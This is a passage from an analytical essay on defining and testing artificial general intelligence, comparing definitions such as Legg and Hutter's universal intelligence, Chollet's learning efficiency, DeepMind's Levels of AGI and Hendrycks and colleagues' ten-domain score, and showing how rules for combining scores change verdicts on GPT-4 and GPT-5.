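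The charge is only partly fair. Gubrud's definition, ten years older, was about replacing people in industry and war, so the term has no single original meaning. Chen and colleagues also openly dropped autonomy, which Sartori's rules allow. But Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro are right that the change matters, because anyone who takes "AGI" to include pursuing goals will misread the headline.

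They also make factual claims that could turn out false. They wrote that, as of early 2026, language models lacked persistent goals, struggled with long chains of reasoning, performed inconsistently outside curated tests, and depended on people to set tasks, check results and correct errors. Some of these claims soon became outdated. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against the claim that models can't cope with unfamiliar environments, although puzzles are only one kind of environment. The three also discounted AI proofs of some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the proofs came mainly from searching and recombining existing techniques. By that reasoning, a proof with a really new idea should count in a system's favor.

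Another argument in the reply makes the verdict harder to change. The three point out that similar behavior can come from different processes, so behavior alone cannot establish intelligence. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen, but this does not show that they could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models and human evaluators often gave news sources the same final ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

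The news study supports this argument less than it seems to. The researchers found the difference by observing more behavior, namely how confident the models and the people were and which reasons they gave. The study shows that matching final answers are weak evidence, and a test that also scored confidence would have detected the difference.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further in a comment on Daily Nous. He argues that a large enough look-up table could answer anything a person might type, but that nobody would call it intelligent. The table would have to be enormous. An alphabet of 30 characters allows 30¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 characters, or more than 10¹⁴⁷, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin grants that nobody could build the table but considers this irrelevant, because he means the example to show that intelligence is not by definition a matter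 of behavior.

He is right about the definition. But when another commenter asked whether performance alone could convince him that a machine was intelligent, he said no. His view still has content, since he would accept evidence about how a system produces its answers and how it came to exist. To make it testable, he would have to say which kinds of process qualify. He also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system with generally good answers can be smaller than the visible universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent.

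According to Erika Johnson, Chen and colleagues discuss the objection that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. If models did fail on such problems across the board, the critics' prediction would be right and the essay's case would be much weaker. Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro also ask for success on new problems, so both sides could accept the same test. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as new because, as the three complain, developers often train models on benchmark questions or close imitations of them.

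*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because creating it would require modeling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. No benchmark result seems likely to change this view. The claim that no machine will ever be AGI can still be bold in Popper's sense, since a single AGI would refute it, but only if the paper specifies what a machine would have to do to count as one. The paper also cites recent audits that found faults in the way researchers run benchmarks. If those faults are the reason to disregard high scores, a high score on a sound test should count against its claim. If no score on any test would count against it, the case rests entirely on the mathematical argument, and better benchmarks are irrelevant.

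### Three exclusions and six cases

Under the corrected definition, for example, an AGI is an artificial system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do through text. Three exclusions might go with this definition.

- Range: a system is not AGI if it cannot attempt tasks in mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, the areas that Chen and colleagues name.
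- Competence: a system is not AGI if it fails more than a quarter of a list of 200 tasks. At least nine in ten adults must be able to do each task, and someone must write the list after the system is finished.
- Independence: a system is not AGI if people do any of the thinking once it has received a task.

| Case | Range | Competence | Independence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Fails | Fails | Passes | Not AGI |
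| Chess engine | Fails | Fails | Passes | Not AGI |
| Early language-model chatbot | Passes | Fails | Passes | Not AGI |
| Frontier model of late 2026 | Passes | Needs testing | Passes if nobody helps it | Open |
| One adult | Passes | Usually passes | Fails | Not AGI |
| Large company | Passes | Passes | Fails | Not AGI |

The company is the least obvious case. People create companies, and a large one can do nearly any cognitive task that a person can, so Nvidia would arguably meet the definition without the independence rule. Companies are a good test because few people who write definitions of AGI have them in mind.

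Although adults aren't artificial, applying the rules on range and competence to a typical adult checks whether those rules demand too much. Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, while acknowledging that some thinkers deny it. On that assumption, a typical adult should pass both rules. Suppose the competence rule instead required a system to match the median person in all ten faculties on DeepMind's list. Half of all adults fall below the median in any one faculty. If the ten were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would reach the median in all of them. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so more would pass, but many ordinary people would still fail. Under the rule that nine in ten adults can do each task, adults on average fail at most a tenth of the list.

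Writing the list late rules out Maudlin's table in practice, because any table that someone could build would lack most of the answers. The definition rightly leaves open whether the frontier model qualifies, since people disagree about that case. Walsh could add his eight-year-old's tasks to the list if adults can also do them through text. Someone who thinks that an AGI must remember last month's conversations would need another exclusion, because a system without long-term memory could pass these three exclusions.

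### Near misses and grey zones

Ruling out a pocket calculator as AGI achieves little because it is easy. Political scientists have a similar problem when they study why revolutions or wars happen and need cases without one for comparison. Mahoney and Goertz's rule in *The Possibility Principle* (2004), as quoted in *Appendix F*, a note on case selection in a later study, is that researchers should include only cases in which the outcome was possible and set aside the others as uninformative. For example, we can't learn what prevents revolutions by studying an uninhabited island.

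Saying that a calculator is not AGI is less informative than ruling out a system that a reasonable person might have called AGI. It is therefore useful to ask anyone who announces AGI which system came closest without qualifying, because the answer would help show where their threshold lies. Brockman, for example, could say whether the model that OpenAI released before Astra belonged to the AGI era, and Chen and colleagues could name the last language model that fell short.

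An exclusion also fails if its wording is as vague as the term. As Erika Johnson describes it, the essay's requirement of strong performance excludes "superficial engagement", but anyone unsure whether a performance is strong will be just as unsure whether it is superficial. The reply's contrast between intelligence and "statistical approximation" has the same weakness. Readers can't use it to classify anything unless the reply explains how the two would differ in a test or in a system's inner workings. Naming a particular system or result that the term excludes avoids this problem.

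Even a sharp exclusion gives little information about the things it excludes. In a collection of exercises on research methods, Goertz (2022) generally advises against defining a concept by negation, because the cases outside it may have little in common. "Not AGI" covers calculators, weak chatbots and large companies, which fail for different reasons. Schneider (2010), in *Issues in Measuring Political Regimes*, makes a similar point about authoritarian governments, which scholars had often treated as whatever remained after they identified the democracies. He recommends describing each type of regime by asking the same questions about all of them, such as who rules, how, why and how much. Rating every AI system on range, competence and independence likewise gives each kind of system its own description. This approach is consistent with Sartori's, since he offered negation as a minimum for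 the broadest concepts and wanted more precise definitions for the narrower concepts below them.

Some systems will still fall close to the line. Collier and Adcock (1999) report in *Democracy and Dichotomies* that prominent scholars disagree sharply over whether democracy is a yes-or-no matter or one of degree, and that the choice affects what research finds. V-Dem, a project that rates how democratic countries are, has used both approaches. It gives each country a score from 0 to 1, then classes those above 0.5 as democracies if their elections also meet certain conditions. But the scores have margins of error, so some countries could belong on either side. Goertz quotes figures that put 12 percent of countries in this grey zone in 2016. When the researchers left out ambiguous cases, V-Dem's agreement with the rival measure it had matched least rose from 88.5 to 91.7 percent. Goertz asks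 his students whether such cases should have their own category, "cannot tell".

The competence rule needs a grey zone too. If the 200 tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, a system that would fail a quarter of the whole pool could easily fail anywhere from 38 to 62 of them by luck. Testers should therefore call any result in that range undecided. They should announce the range before they run the test, so that they can't move an unwelcome result into the grey zone afterward. They can narrow the zone by writing more tasks. With 800 tasks instead of 200, the margin shrinks from about six percentage points to about three.

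## Fixing who is compared, on which tasks and under what conditions

Testers can apply the competence rule, with its list of 200 tasks, because it specifies the people used for comparison, the tasks and the pass mark. Most definitions and announcements instead use some version of "human-level" without specifying any of these.

If a company claims that its system translates contracts from Spanish into English at a human level, it has to answer six questions before anyone can test the claim:

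- **Which people?** Most adults cannot read Spanish, so a system that knows a few hundred words outperforms the median adult. Legal translators are much harder to match.
- **Which tasks?** A one-page lease is easier than a merger agreement.
- **What share of them?** The system may match people on six contracts in ten or on all of them.
- **How reliably?** It may succeed on every attempt or only on the best of five.
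- **At what cost?** A perfect translation that takes a month is no use to a client who signs tomorrow.
- **With what tools?** A translator with a legal dictionary does better than one without.

The company can change any of these answers and still use the phrase "human-level". If it first tested its system against legal translators and now tests it against students of Spanish, the phrase covers weaker systems than before, and a reader of the announcement cannot tell that the comparison has changed.

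The share of tasks a system can do is easy to confuse with how reliably it does them, because "90 percent correct" can describe either. One system might translate 90 of 100 contracts correctly every time and always fail on the other ten. Another might get each of the 100 right nine times in ten. A law firm can learn which contracts to keep away from the first system, but it has to check everything the second produces. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) separates the two by measuring the highest score that a system reaches on all but a stated fraction of tasks. If that fraction is 5 percent, the first system scores zero and the second scores 90 percent.

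How often each task comes up also matters. Suppose a system handles every contract correctly except those with handwritten changes. If these make up 2 percent of the test but 20 percent of a law firm's files, the system scores 98 percent on the test but handles only 80 percent of the firm's files correctly. Majumdar argues that a claim of AGI is undefined, rather than false, until the speaker specifies a set of tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them and limits on resources such as computing power, time and tools.

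He also rejects "human-level" as a basis for a definition, because people differ in education, culture and the tools they use. This is a good objection when the comparison group is unspecified, but researchers can meet it by testing a stated sample of people.

### Every task a computer could set

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, leave people out of the comparison, so they don't have to choose which people to include. They treat any test as an exchange in which an agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

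Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a coin game.
- **Σ** means a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
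- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 13 bits has a weight of 1/8,192. A perfect result in the 10-bit environment therefore adds as much to the score as perfect results in eight 13-bit environments.

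The weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter want agents that follow this principle to score well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement matters because the weights determine which tasks count most.

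Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure. It can expect a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue earns little in any other environment. Legg and Hutter argue that even a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would outscore it, because simple patterns can be exploited almost anywhere. They do not know how people would score, but suspect that some learning algorithms might do well by comparison, since much of the human brain is specialized for the human senses.

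Nobody can calculate the score of any person or machine with this formula, although it is exact and no other definition of intelligence covers more tasks. To find K(μ), someone would have to confirm that no shorter program describes the environment. Some shorter candidates may run for a very long time, and there is no general method for determining whether they will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is only "asymptotically computable", so it is not straightforward to build a practical test from it. A computer can keep improving its estimate, but there is no way to calculate how far off the estimate still is.

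The formula also leaves open the choice of idealized computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A program's length depends on that machine's language. Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. But a change of ten bits can multiply or divide a weight by 1,024, which may be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents.

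Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they offer a definition and not a practical test, and defend this by comparing intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined it as one that passes a certain list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. This is a good reason not to equate intelligence with one test. But someone who announces that a system is AGI still has to name an observation that would prove them wrong, and a score nobody can calculate doesn't provide one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the score more modestly, as a hypothetical quantity to explain what "progress" in AI means.

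### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's charter limits the tasks to "economically valuable work", which makes them much easier to find because researchers can look up what people do in their jobs and what they earn. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) count this focus on economic value as a strength, but point out that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price.

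The charter requires AGI to outperform humans at "most" of this work, without specifying whether to measure work by number of workers or by wages. Suppose a town has ten lawyers who each earn $300,000 and 90 cleaners who each earn $30,000. The lawyers earn $3 million of the town's $5.7 million in wages. A system that outperforms only the lawyers would meet the requirement if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of workers, because only one worker in ten is a lawyer.

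The word "humans" is also open to interpretation. Almost any surgical robot would outperform people in general at surgery, because most people have no surgical training, but outperforming surgeons is much harder. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd interprets the charter to mean that, for almost any job, an employer would prefer to hire the AI. This interpretation is sensible, and it answers two of the six questions, because employers choose among qualified applicants and consider what they cost. But the charter does not state it, so OpenAI could adopt a looser interpretation without changing the charter's wording.

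OpenAI's charter doesn't specify whether "work" includes physical labor. Morris and colleagues infer that it does not, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also see a problem with definitions that require a system to produce economic value, since laws or customs may keep people from using a capable system. They recommend judging a system by what it could do if people used it.

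### Skilled adults and educated adults

The framework that Morris and colleagues proposed at Google DeepMind, known as Levels of AGI, gives the clearest answer to the question "which people?" It rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task, and on generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. Above that level, the comparison group consists of adults who have the relevant skill:

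| Level | Performance compared with skilled adults |
|---|---|
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

For example, testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The comparison group changes with each task, so a "Competent AGI" has to match the median programmer at programming and the median translator at translation. No individual could do this across most cognitive tasks, so the bar is higher than the word "Competent" suggests. Todd defends the choice of skilled adults by arguing that employers don't fill most jobs with people picked at random.

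Having several levels lets rival definitions fit into the same framework. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas's view, that language models are already AGI, at the Emerging level, OpenAI's charter at the Virtuoso level, and several other definitions at the Competent level. People who disagree about the word "AGI" can then at least agree on the level they mean.

The framework is less precise about tasks. General systems must reach their level on "most" of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list, whether some are compulsory and what proportion a system must pass, though they expect the proportion to be very high but below 100 percent. They also write that critics can show a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. But if a system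 may fail some tasks, one failure doesn't disprove that it has reached the level, and without a stated proportion, nobody knows how many failures would.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, proposes testing ten mental faculties instead of occupational skills. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give the same tasks to the system and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to finishing high school in the United States). They would then report the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

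A system below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness by this standard. A system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample in each. The strictest profile that Burnell and colleagues describe is the 99th percentile in all ten. They would still want further scrutiny of such a system before drawing conclusions, because a sample can't include the full range of human ability.

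Burnell and colleagues are also more careful than most about test conditions, requiring that people and systems receive the same instructions and have access to the same tools. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. They recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They would measure speed separately, since a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

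Giving both sides the same tools is a good rule for measuring mental ability, but we still have to choose which tools. Morris and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. Comparing such a car with a person driving a car without modern safety features would be a poor test of whether it is safe enough, because most of the cars it would replace have some. A reader who commented on Todd's article objects more broadly that human ability varies by orders of magnitude with the tools and time allowed. A mathematician can do far more with paper than without it, and more still with software. The reader concludes that any human standard is arbitrary. It is, as the length of a race is, but results can still be compared once the tools and time are specified.

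### Learning instead of skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, supports his objection to tests of skill with the example of OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2 that trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula is

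intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Value is how much the tester cares about a task, and skill is the level the system reaches on it. Difficulty is how far the system has to go beyond what it already knew and what its training covered. Priors are the relevant information it had before training, and experience is the relevant new information it received during training.

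Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4, so its fraction is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The second needs experience of 1.9, so its fraction is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 1.9), or 0.25. The first scores four times as high because it needed less experience, although a test of final skill would show no difference between them.

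A definition in terms of learning has the advantage of covering tasks nobody has thought of yet. But Chollet measures difficulty, priors and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter measure complexity, so his exact score can't be calculated either. ARC Prize uses a simpler version, defining AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that testers count the actions a player needs in the puzzles and compare the total with a human baseline. Anyone can count actions, but the count leaves out what a system learned before the test. To reduce the advantage of earlier learning, Chollet recommends tasks that require no language, symbols or other acquired knowledge.

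ARC Prize considers the automation of most economically valuable work a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) describes learning efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the broad everyday notion reduces to it. Chen and colleagues describe a chess master who took ten years to learn and now plays as well as a faster learner. Chollet's formula rates the slow learner lower, but most people would probably call both masters equally good at chess and hesitate over which one is more intelligent.

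### A well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, are the most specific about tasks. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. To decide which abilities this includes, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the way people's results on many mental tests vary together. The definition covers ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each domain makes up 10 percent of the total score, and a system is AGI if it scores 100 percent.

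Each domain contains narrower abilities with sample tasks. One common-sense question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Anyone can ask a system such questions and check the answers by hand, which makes this definition far easier to apply than Legg and Hutter's.

In return, it covers less. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities and specialized occupational knowledge, and describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". The comparison group is less definite than the tasks. They want abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all such people. But the sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the use of contrapposto, a relaxed standing pose, in ancient sculpture. Few well-educated adults could answer both, though many could answer one. Burnell and colleagues cite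 this work among existing efforts that they say lack robust comparisons with human performance. Researchers could find out whether a real person can score 100 percent by giving the whole set of tasks to a sample of graduates.

### Systems that divide the definitions

Each definition includes some possible system that another definition excludes. Universal intelligence has no pass mark, so its row describes a system that would score well.

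| Definition | A system it could cover | A definition that excludes the system |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Quickly masters abstract games but has no language or knowledge of the world | Hendrycks and colleagues, because it cannot read or write |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most jobs after vast training on each, but learns new jobs very slowly | ARC Prize, because people learn more efficiently |
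| Levels of AGI, Competent | Matches skilled adults at most cognitive tasks and learns new skills, but cannot process sound | Hendrycks and colleagues, because hearing is one of the ten domains |
| Burnell and colleagues, median in all ten faculties | Slightly better than the median educated adult in every faculty, but no match for trained lawyers or programmers | Levels of AGI, because it falls short of the median skilled adult |
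| ARC Prize | Knows little, but learns any new task as efficiently as a person | OpenAI's charter, because it cannot do any job yet |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Has a graduate's general education and mental abilities, but no occupational training | OpenAI's charter, because trained workers outperform it |

The two Google DeepMind standards classify the same system differently, even though Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both. Both papers state their comparison groups, so neither applies the term too loosely. But a journalist who writes that a model "meets DeepMind's standard for AGI" has to specify which standard, because the later one requires much less expertise.

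### Whether people are general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that no definition limited to human tasks is truly general. They argue that people are good at what their ancestors needed for survival and mistake this for generality because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever, is weak compared with chess programs, and people call him good only because they compare him with other people. On this view, it is circular to define generality by what humans do and then present humans as the model of generality.

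DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of each, so they can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

Chollet agrees that people are specialized but draws the opposite conclusion. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb but could not survive on Venus, yet "fitness" is still a meaningful term. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route between a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest one, and they cannot picture a four-dimensional space. He considers a human standard necessary because any measure of intelligence needs a range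 of tasks, and human tasks are the only range that researchers can currently study meaningfully. Hendrycks and colleagues use a human standard for the simpler reason that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that "general" implies too much, but an inaccurate name does less harm than an unstated comparison group. "Atom", for example, comes from a Greek word for "uncuttable", and physicists kept it after they had split the atom because they could still tell what counted as an atom.

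Their case against Legg and Hutter's definition is partly sound, because no agent with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats any other on average over all possible problems. But as Chollet points out, the theorem gives every problem equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, so some agents can do better than others on their measure.

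Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with an intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. Their standard is broader than a purely human one, but it still needs a comparison group, and they deliberately leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

### A claim with every place filled

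The claim "this system matches humans at most cognitive tasks" resembles several of these definitions and leaves all six questions open. The following is one of many reasonable sets of answers.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which people? | For each task, 20 people with at least three years in the occupation | Untrained people would make the claim too easy |
| Which tasks? | 500, which testers draw at random from a published list of computer tasks in 50 occupations | The company cannot pick tasks that suit its system |
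| What share? | More than half | This is the least that "most" can mean |
| How reliably? | At least five attempts in ten | A typical practitioner does no better |
| At what cost? | The same time limit, and no more money than the people earn for the task | Unlimited time or money could hide a weakness |
| With what tools? | The same software and internet access, with no AI for the people and no human help for the system | Otherwise the test would compare teams of people and AI |

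Here, an attempt "matches" the 20 people if graders who do not know who did the work score it at least as high as the group's median. By definition, about half of the people's own work falls below that median, so requiring a match in nine attempts out of ten would demand much more consistency than people have.

Chance also limits the share of tasks that the rule can require. Suppose a system is exactly as good as a practitioner picked at random for each attempt, and so has an even chance of success each time. It would succeed at least five times in ten on only about 62 percent of the tasks. If the rule required 90 percent, this system would fail despite matching people perfectly, unless the testers lowered the mark to three successes in ten.

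With these answers, the claim becomes:

> Version 2 of this system, in its standard harness, succeeds on more than 250 of 500 tasks drawn at random from a published list of computer work in 50 occupations. It succeeds on a task if, in at least five of ten attempts, blind graders score its work at least as high as the median of 20 people with three years' experience in the occupation. The system and the people have the same instructions, software, internet access and time limit. The system gets no human help, the people get no AI help, and the system's work costs no more than the people's pay.

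The sentence is clumsy. A critic could also object that paid computer work leaves out much of human thought, such as following a novel or comforting a friend. The critic can now propose a different list of tasks and keep the other answers. With the current list, the claim is false if the system succeeds on 250 tasks or fewer.

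## Combining many scores into one verdict

The claim about 500 computer tasks depends only on how many tasks the system succeeds on. The test has about ten tasks from each of 50 occupations, so a system could fail every task in 20 occupations and still pass. Someone who thinks a general system must be at least passable at every job would combine the scores differently, and could reach the opposite verdict from the same results.

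The two rules differ in compensability, the degree to which a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another. A university that awards degrees on a student's average mark allows a lot of compensation, since a high essay mark can offset a poor exam mark. A driving license allows none between the written test and the road test, since applicants must pass both.

### From the average to the weakest link

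Mathematicians have a family of averages, called generalized means, that differ only in how much compensation they allow. For *n* scores from x₁ to xₙ, the formula is

M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The exponent *p* sets the compensability, and lowering it gives the low scores more influence.

- **p = 1** gives the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average.
- **p = 0** gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. The formula itself breaks down at zero, but this is the value it approaches.
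- **p = −1** gives the harmonic mean, *n* divided by the sum of 1/x for every score.
- **As p falls toward minus infinity**, the result approaches the lowest score. This is the weakest-link rule.

Two systems with the same ordinary average can therefore end up far apart:

| Rule | Scores of 50 and 50 | Scores of 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 30 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 18 |
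| Minimum | 50 | 10 |

A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are.

### GPT-5's scores from 2025

Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten domains equally and add up the points, which is equivalent to taking an arithmetic mean. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced both, but the scores still show how much the verdict depends on the rule for combining them. Each score is a percentage of full marks in its domain.

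| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **27** | **57** |

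On average, GPT-5 scored a little over halfway to AGI, more than double GPT-4's score. Under the weakest-link rule, both models scored 0 because neither could store new memories. If 50 is a pass, GPT-5 passed five of the ten domains.

Some accounts put GPT-5's score at 58 percent instead of 57. In the current version of the paper, the summary lists working memory as 5 points out of 10, but the components (2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and 1 for linking the senses) add up to 4. The project's website, where Hendrycks and colleagues give 57, matches the components. The extra point hardly changes the average, but it raises working memory to 50 percent, so anyone who counts passes would find that GPT-5 passed six domains, a majority.

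Hendrycks and colleagues describe their equal weights as one of many possible configurations. If memory storage counted for 20 percent of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's average would fall to 51. This reweighting changes the result much less than using the lowest domain score instead of the average.

All the rules give the same verdict when the cutoff is a perfect score. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve "AGI" for a score of 100, and since no domain score can exceed 100, a system can average 100 only by getting full marks in all ten domains. Under their definition, a strong domain therefore can't make up for a weak one. The choice of rule matters for any lower cutoff and for statements about progress, such as "halfway to AGI".

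People do use cutoffs below 100. The forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses the average score, although the article describes a full system as "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, Khoja was more confident because of newer models, and put the bar at 95 or more. A model could meet that bar with full marks in nine domains and 50 in storing memories, so the forecast could come true while a serious weakness remained.

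### A stricter score and the problem of zero

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean can make a system look general even when it fails completely at something essential. But Fourati rejects the minimum as a measure of progress, because it stays the same until the weakest domain improves. As a compromise, the paper proposes calculating the generalized mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averaging the results.

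Fourati's published results start from the version of the profile that averages 58:

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16, even though its score of 0 at storing memories should make it 0, because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks to keep the calculation from collapsing. Fourati describes this constant as the lowest detectable ability. It makes no visible difference to an arithmetic mean, but a geometric mean of ten scores is multiplied by the constant's tenth root, which is about 0.25. The missing ability therefore cuts the result to about a quarter of what full marks at storing memories would give, instead of to 0.

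A different constant produces a different score. These figures use the profile that averages 57:

| Value in place of the zero | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero itself | 57 | 0 | 22 |
| One millionth of full marks | 57 | 15 | 23 |
| One hundredth of full marks | 57 | 39 | 36 |

A constant of one hundredth would be just as defensible as one millionth, because Hendrycks and colleagues score each domain in whole points out of ten, which is too coarse to distinguish an ability of 1 percent from none. The area under the curve is less sensitive to the constant than the geometric mean is. It barely changes when the constant goes from zero to one millionth, but it still rises by more than half when the constant is one hundredth.

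The constant also affects how much a model appears to improve. Suppose GPT-5's successor gained one point out of ten at storing memories and was otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 58. Its geometric mean would rise from 15 to 49 with Fourati's constant, but only from 39 to 49 with a constant of one hundredth. Fourati imagines a "GPT-6" that scores 30 percent in this domain, and takes the large improvement in its overall score as a sign that fixing one critical weakness can make a whole system more robust. That may be true, but much of the improvement comes from the choice of constant.

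Strict rules also depend on how finely someone divides up the abilities, so anyone who proposes such a rule has to justify the division. Burnell and colleagues treat storing and retrieving memories as one faculty. If Hendrycks and colleagues did the same and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would get 20 for memory and have no domain at zero. Its geometric mean would be 54 without any constant, and its minimum would be 20. Finer divisions would produce more zeros. Fourati points out that GPT-5's 60 for auditory processing combines full marks for recognizing speech and 67 for voice quality with zeros for phonetics, rhythm and musical judgment. Seven of GPT-5's ten domains have at least one component at zero.

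As evidence for the new measure, Fourati notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent on it. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale, and a comparison with other tests would have favored other numbers. For example, Fourati's appendix lists scores for the slightly newer GPT-5.1 of 88 on a test of scientific knowledge and 1 on a set of very hard contest problems.

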